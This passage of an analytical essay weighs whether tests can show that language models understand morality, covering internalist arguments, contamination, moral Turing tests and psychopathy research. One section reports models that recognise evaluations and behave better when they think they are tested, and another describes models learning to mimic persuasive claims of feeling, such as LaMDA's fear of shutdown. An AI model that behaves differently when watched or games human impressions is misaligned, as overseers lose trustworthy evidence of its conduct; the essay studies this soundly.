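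This is hard to accept, since a multiplication table printed by a calculator doesn't itself multiply. Still, McDermott shows that Block's conclusion depends on an intuition about a machine far larger than anything people have experience of. A behaviorist who doesn't share the intuition can reject the conclusion, but must then say that the tapes understand why the colleague shouldn't take the blame.

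### Doing the right thing for the wrong reason

Moral philosophers had reason to care about inner process long before computers existed. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. He does this because honesty is good for business. Kant says the shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, and that his honesty therefore has no moral worth.

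Many philosophers agree with Kant about the shopkeeper without accepting his view that moral worth requires acting from duty. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), and Julia Markovits, in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), argue that a right act earns moral credit if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Overcharging a child is wrong because it takes advantage of someone who trusts you and can't check the price. The shopkeeper doesn't charge fairly for that reason, so his honesty earns him no credit. A chatbot that gives fair advice only because raters rewarded fair-sounding answers would be in the same position. Semler's comparison with the man who holds back a sexist joke suggests roughly the same conclusion.

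Behaviorists will point out that the shopkeeper's motive affects what he would do, since he would cheat a stranger if he knew the stranger would never find out. But if he is convinced that cheats always get caught, he may go his whole life without overcharging anyone, and his record would then be the same as that of a shopkeeper who cared about his customers. A tester who wanted to expose him would first have to shake his conviction.

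However, the example is about credit for actions, and the shopkeeper may understand why it is wrong to cheat a child. He could explain it to his apprentice and apply the same reasoning to new cases. To reach a conclusion about understanding, internalists have to apply their argument to judgments instead of actions. They can say that a correct verdict shows understanding only if the person reached it through the considerations that make it correct. This fits Hills's example of Eleanor, who has the right verdict about eating meat because Mary gave it to her.

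Behaviorists try to capture the same idea by asking whether the verdict would change if the considerations changed. Block's machine shows why internalists want more. Its advice would change whenever it should, because the team prepared a suitable reply for each version of the story, but nothing in the machine weighs one consideration against another.

Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes what his society has taught him, that he is helping to steal Miss Watson's property, and he decides to turn Jim in. Then two armed men looking for runaway slaves ask him whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck finds he can't betray Jim and says the man is white. Afterward he feels he has done wrong and concludes that he is too weak to do right.

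Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit. On the raft, Huck has talked with Jim, heard his hopes and fears, and come to see him as a person like himself, though he never puts this into words. When he protects Jim, he is responding to the fact that Jim is a person, which is what makes protecting him right. If Arpaly is correct, someone can respond to a moral reason that he can't state, even while sincerely believing that he ought to do the opposite.

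Her verdict depends on what moved Huck. If he was only squeamish about a confrontation, he acted well by luck. He would have told the men the same thing in either case, so we can't tell from his answer which explanation is right. We would need to know more about how he behaves or what was going on in his mind.

Sliwa's Julie judges correctly but can't explain why, whereas Huck also gets the verdict wrong. He doesn't believe that he should protect Jim, so by the definition drawn from Hills, he doesn't understand why he should. He would do worse than the shopkeeper on a written ethics exam. That is the right result if the exam is meant to measure understanding in Hills's sense, but the marks don't show how well either of them responds to moral reasons when they act.

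### What the process has to include

Internalists disagree about what the right process is, and the answer affects whether any evidence could show that a machine has it.

The least demanding requirement is causal sensitivity to moral reasons. The system must reach its verdict because of the facts that bear on what is right, such as consent or harm. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, divides responsiveness to moral reasons into noticing these facts, treating them as counting for or against an action, and being able to change a decision when they change. In her example, Aleks can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander or a slower way that would hurt nobody. If he noticed that someone would get hurt but did not count this as a reason to take the slower way, he would have only part of the capacity.

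Whether a system works like this is a factual question. A tester can change one feature of a case and see whether the verdict changes accordingly, and researchers can look inside a model for representations of that feature. Either kind of evidence could mislead, but the requirement doesn't make the question unanswerable. Someone who adopts it can agree with a behaviorist about almost every practical question, and will disagree only about systems like Block's.

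Others require moral emotion. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, whom Semler discusses, argues that nobody can use the concept "morally wrong" correctly without knowing when certain emotions are appropriate. He compares an agent without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that tells her the light frequency of whatever she touches. She could draw most of the conclusions about color that sighted people draw, but Rodogno thinks she would miss some, such as those connecting colors with moods. Semler replies that she could learn that blue calms people, and even why, and that denying she has a concept of red would be far too strict. Some philosophers require affective empathy, which means sharing other people's feelings as well as knowing what they are, and they often cite psychopathy in support.

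Evidence can bear on whether a machine meets the emotional requirement if emotions are partly defined by their effects. Guilt, for example, keeps a person's attention on the harm they caused and pushes them to make amends, and we could look for a state with those effects in a machine. But a sentimentalist may insist that guilt must be felt, in which case the machine would also have to be conscious.

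The philosopher John Searle is the main source of that demand. In a 1980 paper he imagines himself in a room, receiving questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He uses an English rulebook to choose which characters to send back, and his answers are so good that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. He could give the café worker sound advice this way without knowing that anyone had stolen anything. A computer running the rulebook as a program would do nothing that he doesn't do, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. Critics reply that the whole system of man, rulebook and room understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still not understand a word. His original argument was about understanding, but in later versions he made consciousness its real target. He held that both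 depend on causal powers that brains have and programs lack.

Searle's conclusion is much stronger than Block's because it applies to every program, however rich its processing. Choi objects that a finite rulebook would have to contain general procedures and not just a list of answers. That is true, but Searle already assumed the rulebook was a complete program, so the objection doesn't show that following one produces understanding. Block doesn't accept Searle's conclusion either, and thinks some systems that work by manipulating symbols are intelligent.

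Semler's paper directly challenges the consciousness requirement. She means phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like to be in its states, such as pain. She accepts that an agent needs access consciousness, meaning that information is available to it for memory and reasoning, but a system could have that without feeling anything. She finds that Hills's six abilities all consist of reasoning and applying concepts to new cases, and that none requires the agent to feel anything.

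The most serious objection Semler considers comes from the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says that a moral agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though it needn't have felt every kind of pain. Semler replies that people understand wrongs far outside their own experience. Someone who has never been a refugee can grasp why it matters morally that another person is one. We can see that making an octopus suffer is wrong even if we have no idea what its suffering is like. Having a related experience also helps less than we might expect. Someone who has been sad may wrongly assume that she understands depression.

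These examples show that nobody needs a particular experience to understand a particular wrong, but everyone in them is conscious, so they don't show that an agent could understand wrongs without any experience at all. Semler admits this and calls her claim partly speculative because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. A defender of Véliz could add that an agent that had never felt anything would know that pain is bad only on someone else's word, as Eleanor knows that eating meat is wrong.

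Semler's best answer to this also comes from Hills's list. An unfeeling agent that could apply what it knew about pain to new cases wouldn't be in Eleanor's position. Semler asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't a sufficient basis for understanding why causing it is wrong, and they owe her an explanation if they accept Hills's account. Her argument gives less reason to change their minds to those who reject that account because they think feeling a wrong is part of grasping it.

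Moral tests provide little evidence about whether a system meets the consciousness requirement. A philosophical "zombie" is an imaginary being that functions exactly like a person but has no experiences. Semler describes one that has harmed somebody, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. No question about ethics could distinguish it from a person who felt remorse. Evidence might still come from elsewhere. Searle allowed that a machine could understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain, so research on how brains produce consciousness could in principle settle the matter for him. The idleness argument applies in full only to the view that understanding needs an ingredient nobody could detect even by looking inside a system. Even where a moral test can't confirm understanding, it can rule it out, because a system that judges new cases badly lacks understanding on any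 version of the consciousness requirement.

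## The evidential view: the process matters, and behavior can be evidence of it

On the evidential view, internalists are right about what moral understanding is, but behavior can still be good evidence of it. Suppose the chatbot changed its advice to the café worker whenever a morally important fact changed, and kept it when only the wording changed. The most likely explanation would be that the facts were guiding the advice. That explanation could be wrong, so anyone who holds this view has to ask what else might produce the same behavior and how to rule it out.

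Haas and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*. The team came from Google DeepMind and several universities and included May, who explained the work to UAB Reporter.

### Performance and competence

May's distinction between moral performance and moral competence is central to the roadmap. Haas and colleagues wrote that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale." In their view, competence explains the performance, and so gives us a reason to expect it to continue. A behaviorist would find this odd, because if competence is just reliable performance, it can't be evidence for that performance.

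One of their examples of a decision that calls for competence is allocating organ transplants. Suppose a hospital tries a model on 500 past decisions, and the model agrees with the hospital's committee every time. If the model was weighing medical need and the chance of survival, it should also cope with a patient unlike any of the 500. But perhaps doctors wrote longer referral letters for the patients they thought most urgent, and the model was favoring long letters. In that case, its perfect record would give the hospital very little reason to trust it with a patient whose doctor was in a hurry and wrote a short letter.

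Most existing tests would miss this difference. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 studies of language models' moral competence from 2020 to 2025. All but one scored the models' verdicts, while only 33 asked for justifications. Almost all gave the models scenarios in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Only one made a model find those facts in a raw stream of information, and three examined whether a model could tell that it needed to know more. The café worker, for example, doesn't say how she knows that her friend took the money, and a good adviser might ask.

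### Three difficulties

Haas and colleagues call one obstacle the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains that a model may imitate the surface form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments underneath. The café answer has the form of weighing friendship against fairness to the colleague. A model that had learned only the form could argue just as smoothly for the opposite conclusion if the woman told the story from her friend's side, so reading one answer closely won't expose the imitation.

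Another obstacle is that moral verdicts depend on many considerations that affect one another, which the team calls moral multidimensionality. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but usually fine if you are planning a surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent judge has to know which details matter and how one detail changes the importance of another.

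The remaining difficulty is that reasonable people disagree. Some would tell the café worker to go to the manager today, and others would give the friend a few days. A test with one correct answer would mark one group wrong and reward a model for guessing what the test's author thought. Even so, Snoswell and colleagues found that 52 of the 69 studies compared models' judgments with a reference answer, and only 10 assessed whether a verdict fell within a reasonable range.

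Comparing a model with the whole spread of human opinion doesn't solve the problem. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real dilemmas and found that the models' judgments matched people's when most people agreed. When people were divided, the models didn't reflect the range of views and relied on a narrower set of values. That is a shortcoming in a system meant to represent public opinion, but it isn't clearly one in a judge, since one thoughtful person wouldn't reproduce the range of views either.

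Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can remove this difficulty, and they suggest that the world may need an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Such tests would be useful to people who want advice that fits where they live. They would also be especially easy for an opinion predictor to pass, because it is good at predicting what people in a given place think about a case.

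It may be better to test which moral features of a case a model picks out than to score its verdicts. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) checks whether a model keeps picking out the same features after changes that shouldn't matter morally. This doesn't require a correct verdict, or a second language model as judge, whose moral competence someone would first have to establish. However, a model could pass while being consistently wrong, for example by treating a person's wealth as a reason to believe them in every version of a case.

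### A case that only resembles incest

To deal with the facsimile problem, Haas and colleagues recommend test cases that are unlikely to be in the training data and that would mislead a system that relied on resemblance. In their example, a man donates sperm to his own son. UAB Reporter describes this, not quite accurately, as a father becoming his own half-brother, when the man who raises the child is actually the child's half-brother.

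Suppose the son is infertile, and he and his wife want a baby. A clinic fertilizes one of her eggs with sperm from his father, who becomes the child's genetic father, although the family will call him the grandfather. No relatives have had sex. The child's genetic parents are the donor and his daughter-in-law, who aren't related by blood, so the child doesn't face the higher risk of inherited disease that comes with inbreeding. But a description of the arrangement puts "father," "son," "sperm" and "half-brother" close together, and that combination probably appears in a model's training data mostly in discussions of incest.

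The arrangement does raise other concerns. The son or his wife may have felt unable to refuse the offer. They have to decide what to tell the child, and the older man has to be content with being a grandfather. If a model objects that the arrangement is incest, it has responded to a resemblance. If it recognizes that the resemblance is superficial and asks about pressure and secrecy, surface cues are a poor explanation of its answer. Recall is also a poor explanation, provided that little in its training data discussed such a case.

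That condition may not hold. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine has published ethical guidance on egg and sperm donation within families, including from parents to their adult children. A model could have been trained on this guidance and plenty of commentary on it. The case is also a weaker test now that it has appeared in *Nature*, because later models may have been trained on the answer that it isn't incest.

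A model that fails the case may also be behaving much as people do. Psychologists have long studied taboo acts that hurt nobody but most people condemn, often without being able to say why. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested several OpenAI models, including GPT-5, on such cases. If most people's first reaction to the sperm donation is disgust, a model that condemned it might be predicting their opinion accurately. The failure would then count against understanding, but it wouldn't show which kind of imitation produced it.

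### Changing the details and the format

For the difficulty about interacting considerations, Haas and colleagues propose building each test question so that testers can swap details in and out, some of them morally relevant and some not. Applied to the sperm donation, the method might produce versions like these:

| Change to the case | Should it affect the judgment? |
|---|---|
| The donation takes place in spring instead of fall | No |
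| The text says "dad" instead of "father" | No |
| The son's wife doesn't know who the donor is | Yes, because she hasn't consented to this |
| The father threatens to disinherit the son if he refuses | Yes, because the son isn't choosing freely |
| The egg comes from the son's sister | Yes, because the child's genetic parents would be father and daughter |

The last change is especially useful because it turns a case that only resembles inbreeding into one that involves it, while keeping most of the wording. A model that gives both versions the same answer for the same reasons has missed the fact that distinguishes them.

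Changing one detail at a time shows what caused a change in the verdict, but it can miss interactions between details. Suppose the son depends on his father for money, and the father suggested the donation before the son had thought of it. Neither fact is very worrying alone, but together they suggest that the son may have felt he couldn't say no. A tester who changed only one detail at a time would never find out whether the model noticed this. With ten details that can each be present or absent, there are 1,024 versions of the case, and changing them one at a time from a single starting point covers only 11. A good test therefore also needs some combinations, chosen because they ought to affect the verdict.

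Testers should also present the same case in different formats. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" affected responses. A verdict that depends on the labels isn't based on the facts of the case. But a model that has memorized a verdict may give it in every format, so consistency helps show understanding only when the case is also new.

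May told UAB Reporter in April 2026 that he doesn't believe current AI systems have moral competence, but that future ones might, which is why we need to test for it. His claim about current systems is harder to support than his claim about future ones. He also says we have no tests for the capacity that people presume when they talk about a model's "moral expertise." If so, no test has shown that the best models lack it either. Inconsistent answers are evidence against competence in the particular models that gave them, and developers have released several new generations since then.

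### Why good answers may prove little

The main objection to the evidential view is that a language model's training would lead it to show the signs of moral understanding whether or not it had any. A model learns from advice columns, sermons and philosophy papers, and then from people's ratings of its answers. If a thoughtful tone and a mention of the innocent colleague make advice convincing, a model has had plenty of chances to learn this.

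Ignacio Cofone, a legal scholar at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, said in IBM Think's *The AI ethics illusion* that what we see in these models isn't moral reasoning, because they generate text by predicting a plausible continuation. That doesn't follow, because a system might predict text well by working out the facts the text describes, as Keller and Eisenmann argued. It is harder to answer the more modest objection to the evidential view, which is that a model might reason about morality but its answers couldn't be evidence that it does.

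The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch raised an objection of this kind about sentience, the capacity to feel, in an essay for *Aeon*, which York University's YFile (2023) also carried. They begin with animals. No single test shows that an animal feels pain, so scientists look for many markers, much as doctors look for several symptoms of a disease. These markers include nursing a wound until it heals, and giving up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus only when that stimulus is severe enough. Each marker makes it more likely that the animal is in pain. Such evidence helped persuade the UK to recognize octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient in law.

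Andrews and Birch argue that the method fails for language models. In 2022 the engineer Blake Lemoine released conversations in which LaMDA, a Google language model, described a deep fear of being turned off. From a person, those words would be evidence of fear. But LaMDA's training data contained much information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable, and its designers had built it to produce what a human might say. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem. A system without feelings can use human data to mimic the behavior that persuades people it has them, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A model might learn that users who think it is sentient give it higher satisfaction scores.

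The problem extends to facial expressions. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that helps medical students learn how hard to press. When it registers pressure, it makes a pained expression modeled on a typical human response. A grimace is good evidence of pain in a person, but the robot's grimace is evidence only of pressure and the robot's design. Animals don't raise the same worry. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch says that nobody studying a mouse has to wonder whether it knows what humans find persuasive.

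By this argument, much of what impresses people about chatbots' moral advice is weak evidence of understanding, even if the same behavior is good evidence in a friend. Acknowledging both sides, expressing sympathy and naming a principle are all common in the training data, and raters tend to like them.

But Andrews and Birch go too far when they say any marker open to gaming loses its evidential value. It loses all its value only if a system without the capacity would be just as likely to show it as a system with it. Some signs are much harder than others to produce without the capacity. You can pretend to have a headache by saying you have one, but you can't pretend to speak Finnish through an hour's conversation with a Finn. Judging new moral cases well is more like speaking Finnish. A system that "mimicked" all of Hills's abilities in every new case would have them, and an internalist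 could object only to how it produced the results.

Andrews and Birch would prefer tests that look for deep features of a system's architecture, which the system can't game. They admit that nobody knows which features matter for sentience, because theories of consciousness rest on evidence from humans and perhaps their close relatives. They hope to learn more from animals such as octopuses and bees, in which sentience may have evolved separately. It is similarly unclear which features matter for moral understanding, and studying these animals is less likely to help, because they don't explain why acts such as theft are wrong. The difficulty is smaller for internalists who require only causal sensitivity to moral reasons, since they already know what to look for.

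### Contamination

Contamination makes gaming easier because the model's training data may include the test itself as well as the sort of answer people like. Sixty-six of the 69 studies that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed used fixed sets of cases, many taken from questionnaires, online forums and well-known thought experiments. May points out that models have been trained on both the moral questions that experts devised for humans and the commentary on the answers. A model could therefore give the expected verdict on a trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five) and anticipate the usual objections.

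In their essay, Andrews and Birch imagine a model that refuses to write an advertisement for a soldering iron and insists on discussing its feelings instead. This would be startling, but they noticed that any later model that gave the same speech might be copying the one they had published.

In other fields, developers deal with contamination by testing models on material newer than their training data. After GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI built another version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so its skill couldn't have come entirely from memorized answers.

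Ethics is less suited to this method. A new software flaw may call for a new attack, and anyone can check whether the attack works, but a new moral dilemma may just be an old one with different names. If a tester moves the café theft to a bookshop, no search of the training data will find the text, but the usual advice still fits. To rule out recall, testers have to change how the considerations fit together, for example by specifying that the missing money was wages the manager had refused to pay. Snoswell and colleagues see promise in systems that generate new dilemmas during the test, but those systems also have to produce cases that are new in more than their wording.

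### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it notices that someone is testing it. OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, that the model showed more signs of this evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the finding and infers that future versions will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. A comparison of two models is weak evidence for "always," but the trend is a problem for anyone who relies on tests.

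This concern had already come up with the earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the evidence of evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tested the model, said in a passage quoted by Transformer that the model's low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether it was aligned, meaning whether it had the aims its developers intended.

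According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025, showed in about 13 percent of cases that it recognized a test, and generally behaved unusually well afterward. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognition, misbehavior increased in some cases, though the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspected that recognizing a test made the model's ethical principles more salient, and saw no sign of intent to fool the testers.

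These tests measured conduct, so they bear less directly on moral understanding. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test must have some way of telling better behavior from worse. Test awareness therefore casts more doubt on whether a model will act well in ordinary use than on whether it can judge well. But it can also make a test of judgment unreliable. A model that recognizes a philosopher's exam can answer by predicting what a philosopher would approve of, and use a cruder method to answer the café worker, whose message doesn't look like an exam.

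Moral tests are often easy to recognize. More than half of the studies in Snoswell and colleagues' survey used artificial dilemmas, and people rarely write to a chatbot about a runaway trolley. Testers could instead hide a moral problem in an ordinary request. For example, they might ask the model to draft next month's café schedule, and include the manager's instruction to drop the new colleague because of the missing money, along with messages that show who took it. Such a test would be harder to spot and would also show whether the model notices a moral problem that nobody has pointed out.

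### What new cases leave open

Defenders of the evidential view can reply that the objection groups several explanations under "training", and that new cases can rule some of them out. If a case has a new structure, the model can't be repeating a stored verdict. If its wording suggests the wrong answer, as in the sperm donation case, a model that reacts to surface cues should get it wrong. A model that judges many such cases well is probably not relying on stored verdicts or surface cues.

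A novel case doesn't rule out opinion prediction, because a model that knows enough about people can predict their reactions to cases they have never heard of. In the sperm donation case, it could predict disgust from a casual reader and a calm discussion of consent from a bioethicist, then give whichever answer suits the person asking. Testers can make this harder by hiding what they think, or by hinting at one answer in half the trials and the opposite in the other half. That would expose a model that tries to please whoever is asking, but not one that always predicts the judgment of careful people. To expose the second kind, testers would need a case that careful people get wrong and some way of knowing the right answer themselves.

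Testing a system on new cases does nothing to address the objection that it reasons without feeling. A sentimentalist can deny that an unfeeling system understands why the colleague shouldn't take the blame without predicting that it will get the next case wrong.

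## Two earlier tests: the moral Turing test and the test given to psychopaths

Researchers devised behavioral tests of moral understanding before they applied them to chatbots. In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopathic offenders could tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, and in 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted the Turing test to morality. Other researchers have since run versions of both tests. We learn a good deal from the results about what people approve of and how they spot a machine, but much less about who understands morality.

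### A Turing test for morality

Allen, Varner and Zinser hoped their moral Turing test would avoid disagreements about which ethical theory is correct. In the conversational version, a judge discusses moral questions with a person and a machine without knowing which is which. The machine passes if the judge can't identify it more often than by guessing.

Since this rewards eloquence, they also described a version about conduct. The judge reads pairs of descriptions of what a person and a machine did, with no clues to who did what, and again tries to pick out the machine. But they saw that the judge might identify the machine by its better behavior. Suppose money is missing from the till. One agent accuses the newest employee, and the other checks the records of every shift first. A judge with a low opinion of people might guess correctly that the careful agent is the machine, and the machine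 would fail the test because it was careful.

They therefore proposed a comparative test in which judges say whether the machine or the person acted less morally. The machine passes if judges don't choose it more often than the person. They thought even this standard might be too low, because we may want a machine to act better than an ordinary person.

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2016 that imitation is the wrong basis for a moral test, even one about actions. A machine can win by deceiving the judge or with inadequate reasoning, and it may have to behave worse than it could to avoid standing out. Deception is a particular problem in the conversational version, because a machine that honestly answers "Are you a person?" loses at once. Arnold and Scheutz wanted designers to build systems whose reasoning is transparent and reliably indicates how they will behave. That suits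 a robot whose engineers wrote its rules, but nobody writes a language model's reasoning that way.

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the test is about conversation, whereas morality is mainly about what people do. The objection is reasonable for a test of moral agency, though they overlook the version that compares actions. It is weaker against a test of understanding, since people show most of Hills's six abilities by talking.

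### Running the test on GPT-4

When Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues wrote *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), they knew of no earlier systematic attempt to run either the original or the comparative test. Their survey had ten short scenarios. Five involved moral wrongs, such as robbing a passerby at gunpoint, and five breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each scenario, participants saw two short passages explaining why the act was or wasn't wrong, one by a student and one by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

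The researchers gave the humans some advantages. They collected answers from 68 undergraduates in a philosophy course and used the best ones, but they used GPT-4's first attempt. They also asked GPT-4 to be brief, because its original answers were much longer, and cut phrases such as "in my opinion" from both sets of answers. GPT-4's passages still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' passages.

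A representative sample of 299 US adults completed the survey, and 286 passed the attention checks. They first compared the passages without knowing that a machine had written any of them, and only seven guessed that one had. They rated the writer of GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, but saw no difference in compassion. They also agreed more with GPT-4's passages. The lead was consistent but not overwhelming. On agreement, for example, the average participant chose GPT-4 about two more times than the student across the ten pairs.

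The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, and asked participants to identify it. The typical participant got seven out of ten right. So GPT-4 passed the comparative test but failed the original one, much as Allen and his colleagues had feared a machine might. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's passages because they seemed better.

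Their own figures cast some doubt on this. GPT-4's lead in quality was more than twice as large for moral wrongs as for breaches of convention, so if quality had given it away, people should have identified it more easily in the moral cases. They did slightly worse, at 70 percent against 73 percent for breaches of convention. Style is a simpler explanation. About 70 percent of participants mentioned word choice and the same share mentioned length, though they gave these reasons after learning that a machine was involved. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes the high ratings themselves to style.

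Style alone can't explain the raters' preferences in every pair. In the robbery case, the student complained that the robber had taken the money of "a hard-working person," although the scenario doesn't mention the victim's job. GPT-4's passage cited the threat to the victim's life and his right to safety. That is a better reason, and raters could have preferred the passage because of it. But both passages reach a verdict that nobody disputes, and a good reason against armed robbery is easy to find in almost any text on the subject.

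### What gives a machine away

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) provides more evidence about style. The study used 60 scenarios from moral psychology, ranging from when to buy a computer to whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Thirty people and two models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and davinci-003, gave a yes-or-no verdict and a reason for each scenario. Another 230 people then read samples of these answers. For each answer, they guessed whether a human or a machine had written it, earning a small payment if they were correct, and said whether they agreed with it.

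Participants identified the source correctly 64 percent of the time when the machine answers came from davinci-002, and 71 percent when they came from the more advanced davinci-003. Davinci-003's answers were pedantic and tended to repeat the question. When asked whether an act was "appropriate," it would begin by saying that the act was or was not appropriate. Typing errors and the word "I" led participants to suspect a human author.

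Garcia and colleagues then told a model to make davinci-002's answers shorter and simpler, with an occasional spelling mistake, while keeping the same ideas. Detection rates fell, to below 60 percent in cases like the footbridge, though people still did better than chance. If changes in style can bring a machine closer to passing, the test measures something besides moral judgment. These models are several generations old, and Garcia and colleagues warn that the detection rates may not hold for newer ones.

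Garcia and colleagues found that participants agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, regardless of who wrote them. They call this an anti-AI bias and suggest that people favor their own group. However, the study did not assign these beliefs at random, so some participants may have concluded that a machine wrote an answer because they already disagreed with it.

When the researchers looked at who had actually written the answers, they found that agreement depended on the subject. People agreed more with humans about everyday choices that had no moral stakes, but more with davinci-003 about personal dilemmas like the footbridge. The model could have drawn more agreement on these dilemmas without reasoning about them at all, so the result doesn't show that it reasoned better about the hardest cases.

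Suppose 70 percent of people think it is wrong to push the man. Pick one person's verdict at random and show it to another person. They will agree if both say it is wrong or both say it isn't, and the probability of that is

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

A machine that always gives the majority's verdict will get agreement 70 percent of the time. In general, if a share *p* of people hold the majority view, the machine's advantage over a randomly chosen person is

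*p* − [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] = (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*)

This is positive whenever some people dissent from a majority. An opinion predictor can therefore win more agreement than individual people do, just by never taking the minority side. Something like this may have happened with davinci-003, which approved of fewer of the personal sacrifices than the human respondents did. Garcia and colleagues mention that training may push newer models toward socially accepted and less varied answers.

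### Better than the Ethicist?

The claim that people prefer a chatbot to the *New York Times* column The Ethicist is based on a study by the psychologist Danica Dillion and her colleagues. As Scientific American reported, 900 people recruited online compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the column's author, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and rated the model's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct." In an early version of their paper, the researchers wrote that language models had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning. They published it in 2025 under a more careful title, which says that a model rivals an expert ethicist in "perceived moral expertise."

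The word "perceived" matters because, as Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* points out, people don't always recognize good advice, and they are more likely to follow advisers who seem expert, whether or not they are. Appiah's readers also send him hard cases, on which his answer may be unpopular for good reasons. If he tells a woman something she doesn't want to hear about her duty to her brother, and the chatbot tells her more kindly that she has done enough, many readers will prefer the chatbot's answer. They might be right to, but we can't tell from the rating alone.

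Still, high ratings are good evidence that a model doesn't make crude mistakes. A chatbot that told the café worker to plant the missing money in her colleague's bag would have done badly in all of these studies. Beating an experienced columnist also shows that a model can write advice many people find helpful, which matters if the question is whether they will use it.

But ratings do little to distinguish understanding from any of the four kinds of imitation. A model that recalled a good advice column would get good ratings. So would one that responded to the word "gunpoint" with the usual remarks about threats and safety, because those remarks are correct in an ordinary robbery. These studies are least able to exclude opinion prediction, since an opinion predictor forecasts exactly what the ratings measure, which is the raters' approval. Adding more raters would only measure public approval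 more precisely.

Raters also cannot tell whether an adviser feels anything. Thomas (2023) argues in *On the criteria of the imitation for the artificial intelligent systems* that a system's sentience does not matter to the person who attributes moral qualities to it. If he is right, people's willingness to call an adviser virtuous is no evidence that the adviser has feelings.

### Hitting and wearing pajamas to school

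Psychologists had a more promising idea for testing human beings. Instead of asking whether someone's moral answers sound good, they asked whether the person could tell moral wrongs from other kinds. The psychologist Elliot Turiel developed the task in the 1970s to show that even young children draw this distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, a tester describes an act, such as pushing a child off a swing or wearing pajamas to school, and asks questions along these lines:

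1. Is it wrong?
2. Would it still be wrong if the teacher or principal allowed it?
3. Would it be wrong at another school, or at another time?
4. Why is it wrong?

The tester counts a judgment as moral if the participant thinks the act would be wrong anywhere, whatever the authorities said, and as conventional if the participant thinks it is wrong only because of a local rule that someone could change. People usually justify moral judgments by citing harm, injustice or someone's rights. Most children respond differently to the two kinds of act by age four.

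The café has both kinds of rule. If the manager drops the rule that staff must wear black shoes, there is nothing wrong with wearing white ones. But the manager can't make it acceptable to let the new colleague lose her job for something she didn't do. Taking money from the till is less straightforward, because with the owner's permission it wouldn't be theft. Someone who understood why theft is wrong would see this, but a tester with a simple answer key might mark them down for saying that permission matters.

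The task detects what kind of judgment someone makes, not whether the judgment is correct. A man who thinks that eating with one's fingers is wrong in every country, whatever anyone says, has made a moral judgment by Turiel's criteria, even though he is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute over whether the criteria pick out moral judgments. For example, Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt argued that people outside the West treat a much wider range of acts as moral matters than Turiel's definition allows.

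### Psychopaths who condemned everything

Blair gave the task to psychopathic offenders in 1995. His participants were psychiatric hospital patients legally classified as having Psychopathic Disorder, according to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*. He found that they had trouble separating moral from conventional wrongs. The result became influential because it seemed to show that people who lack empathy also fail to grasp how harming others differs from breaking a convention. Philosophers who think moral understanding requires emotion still cite it.

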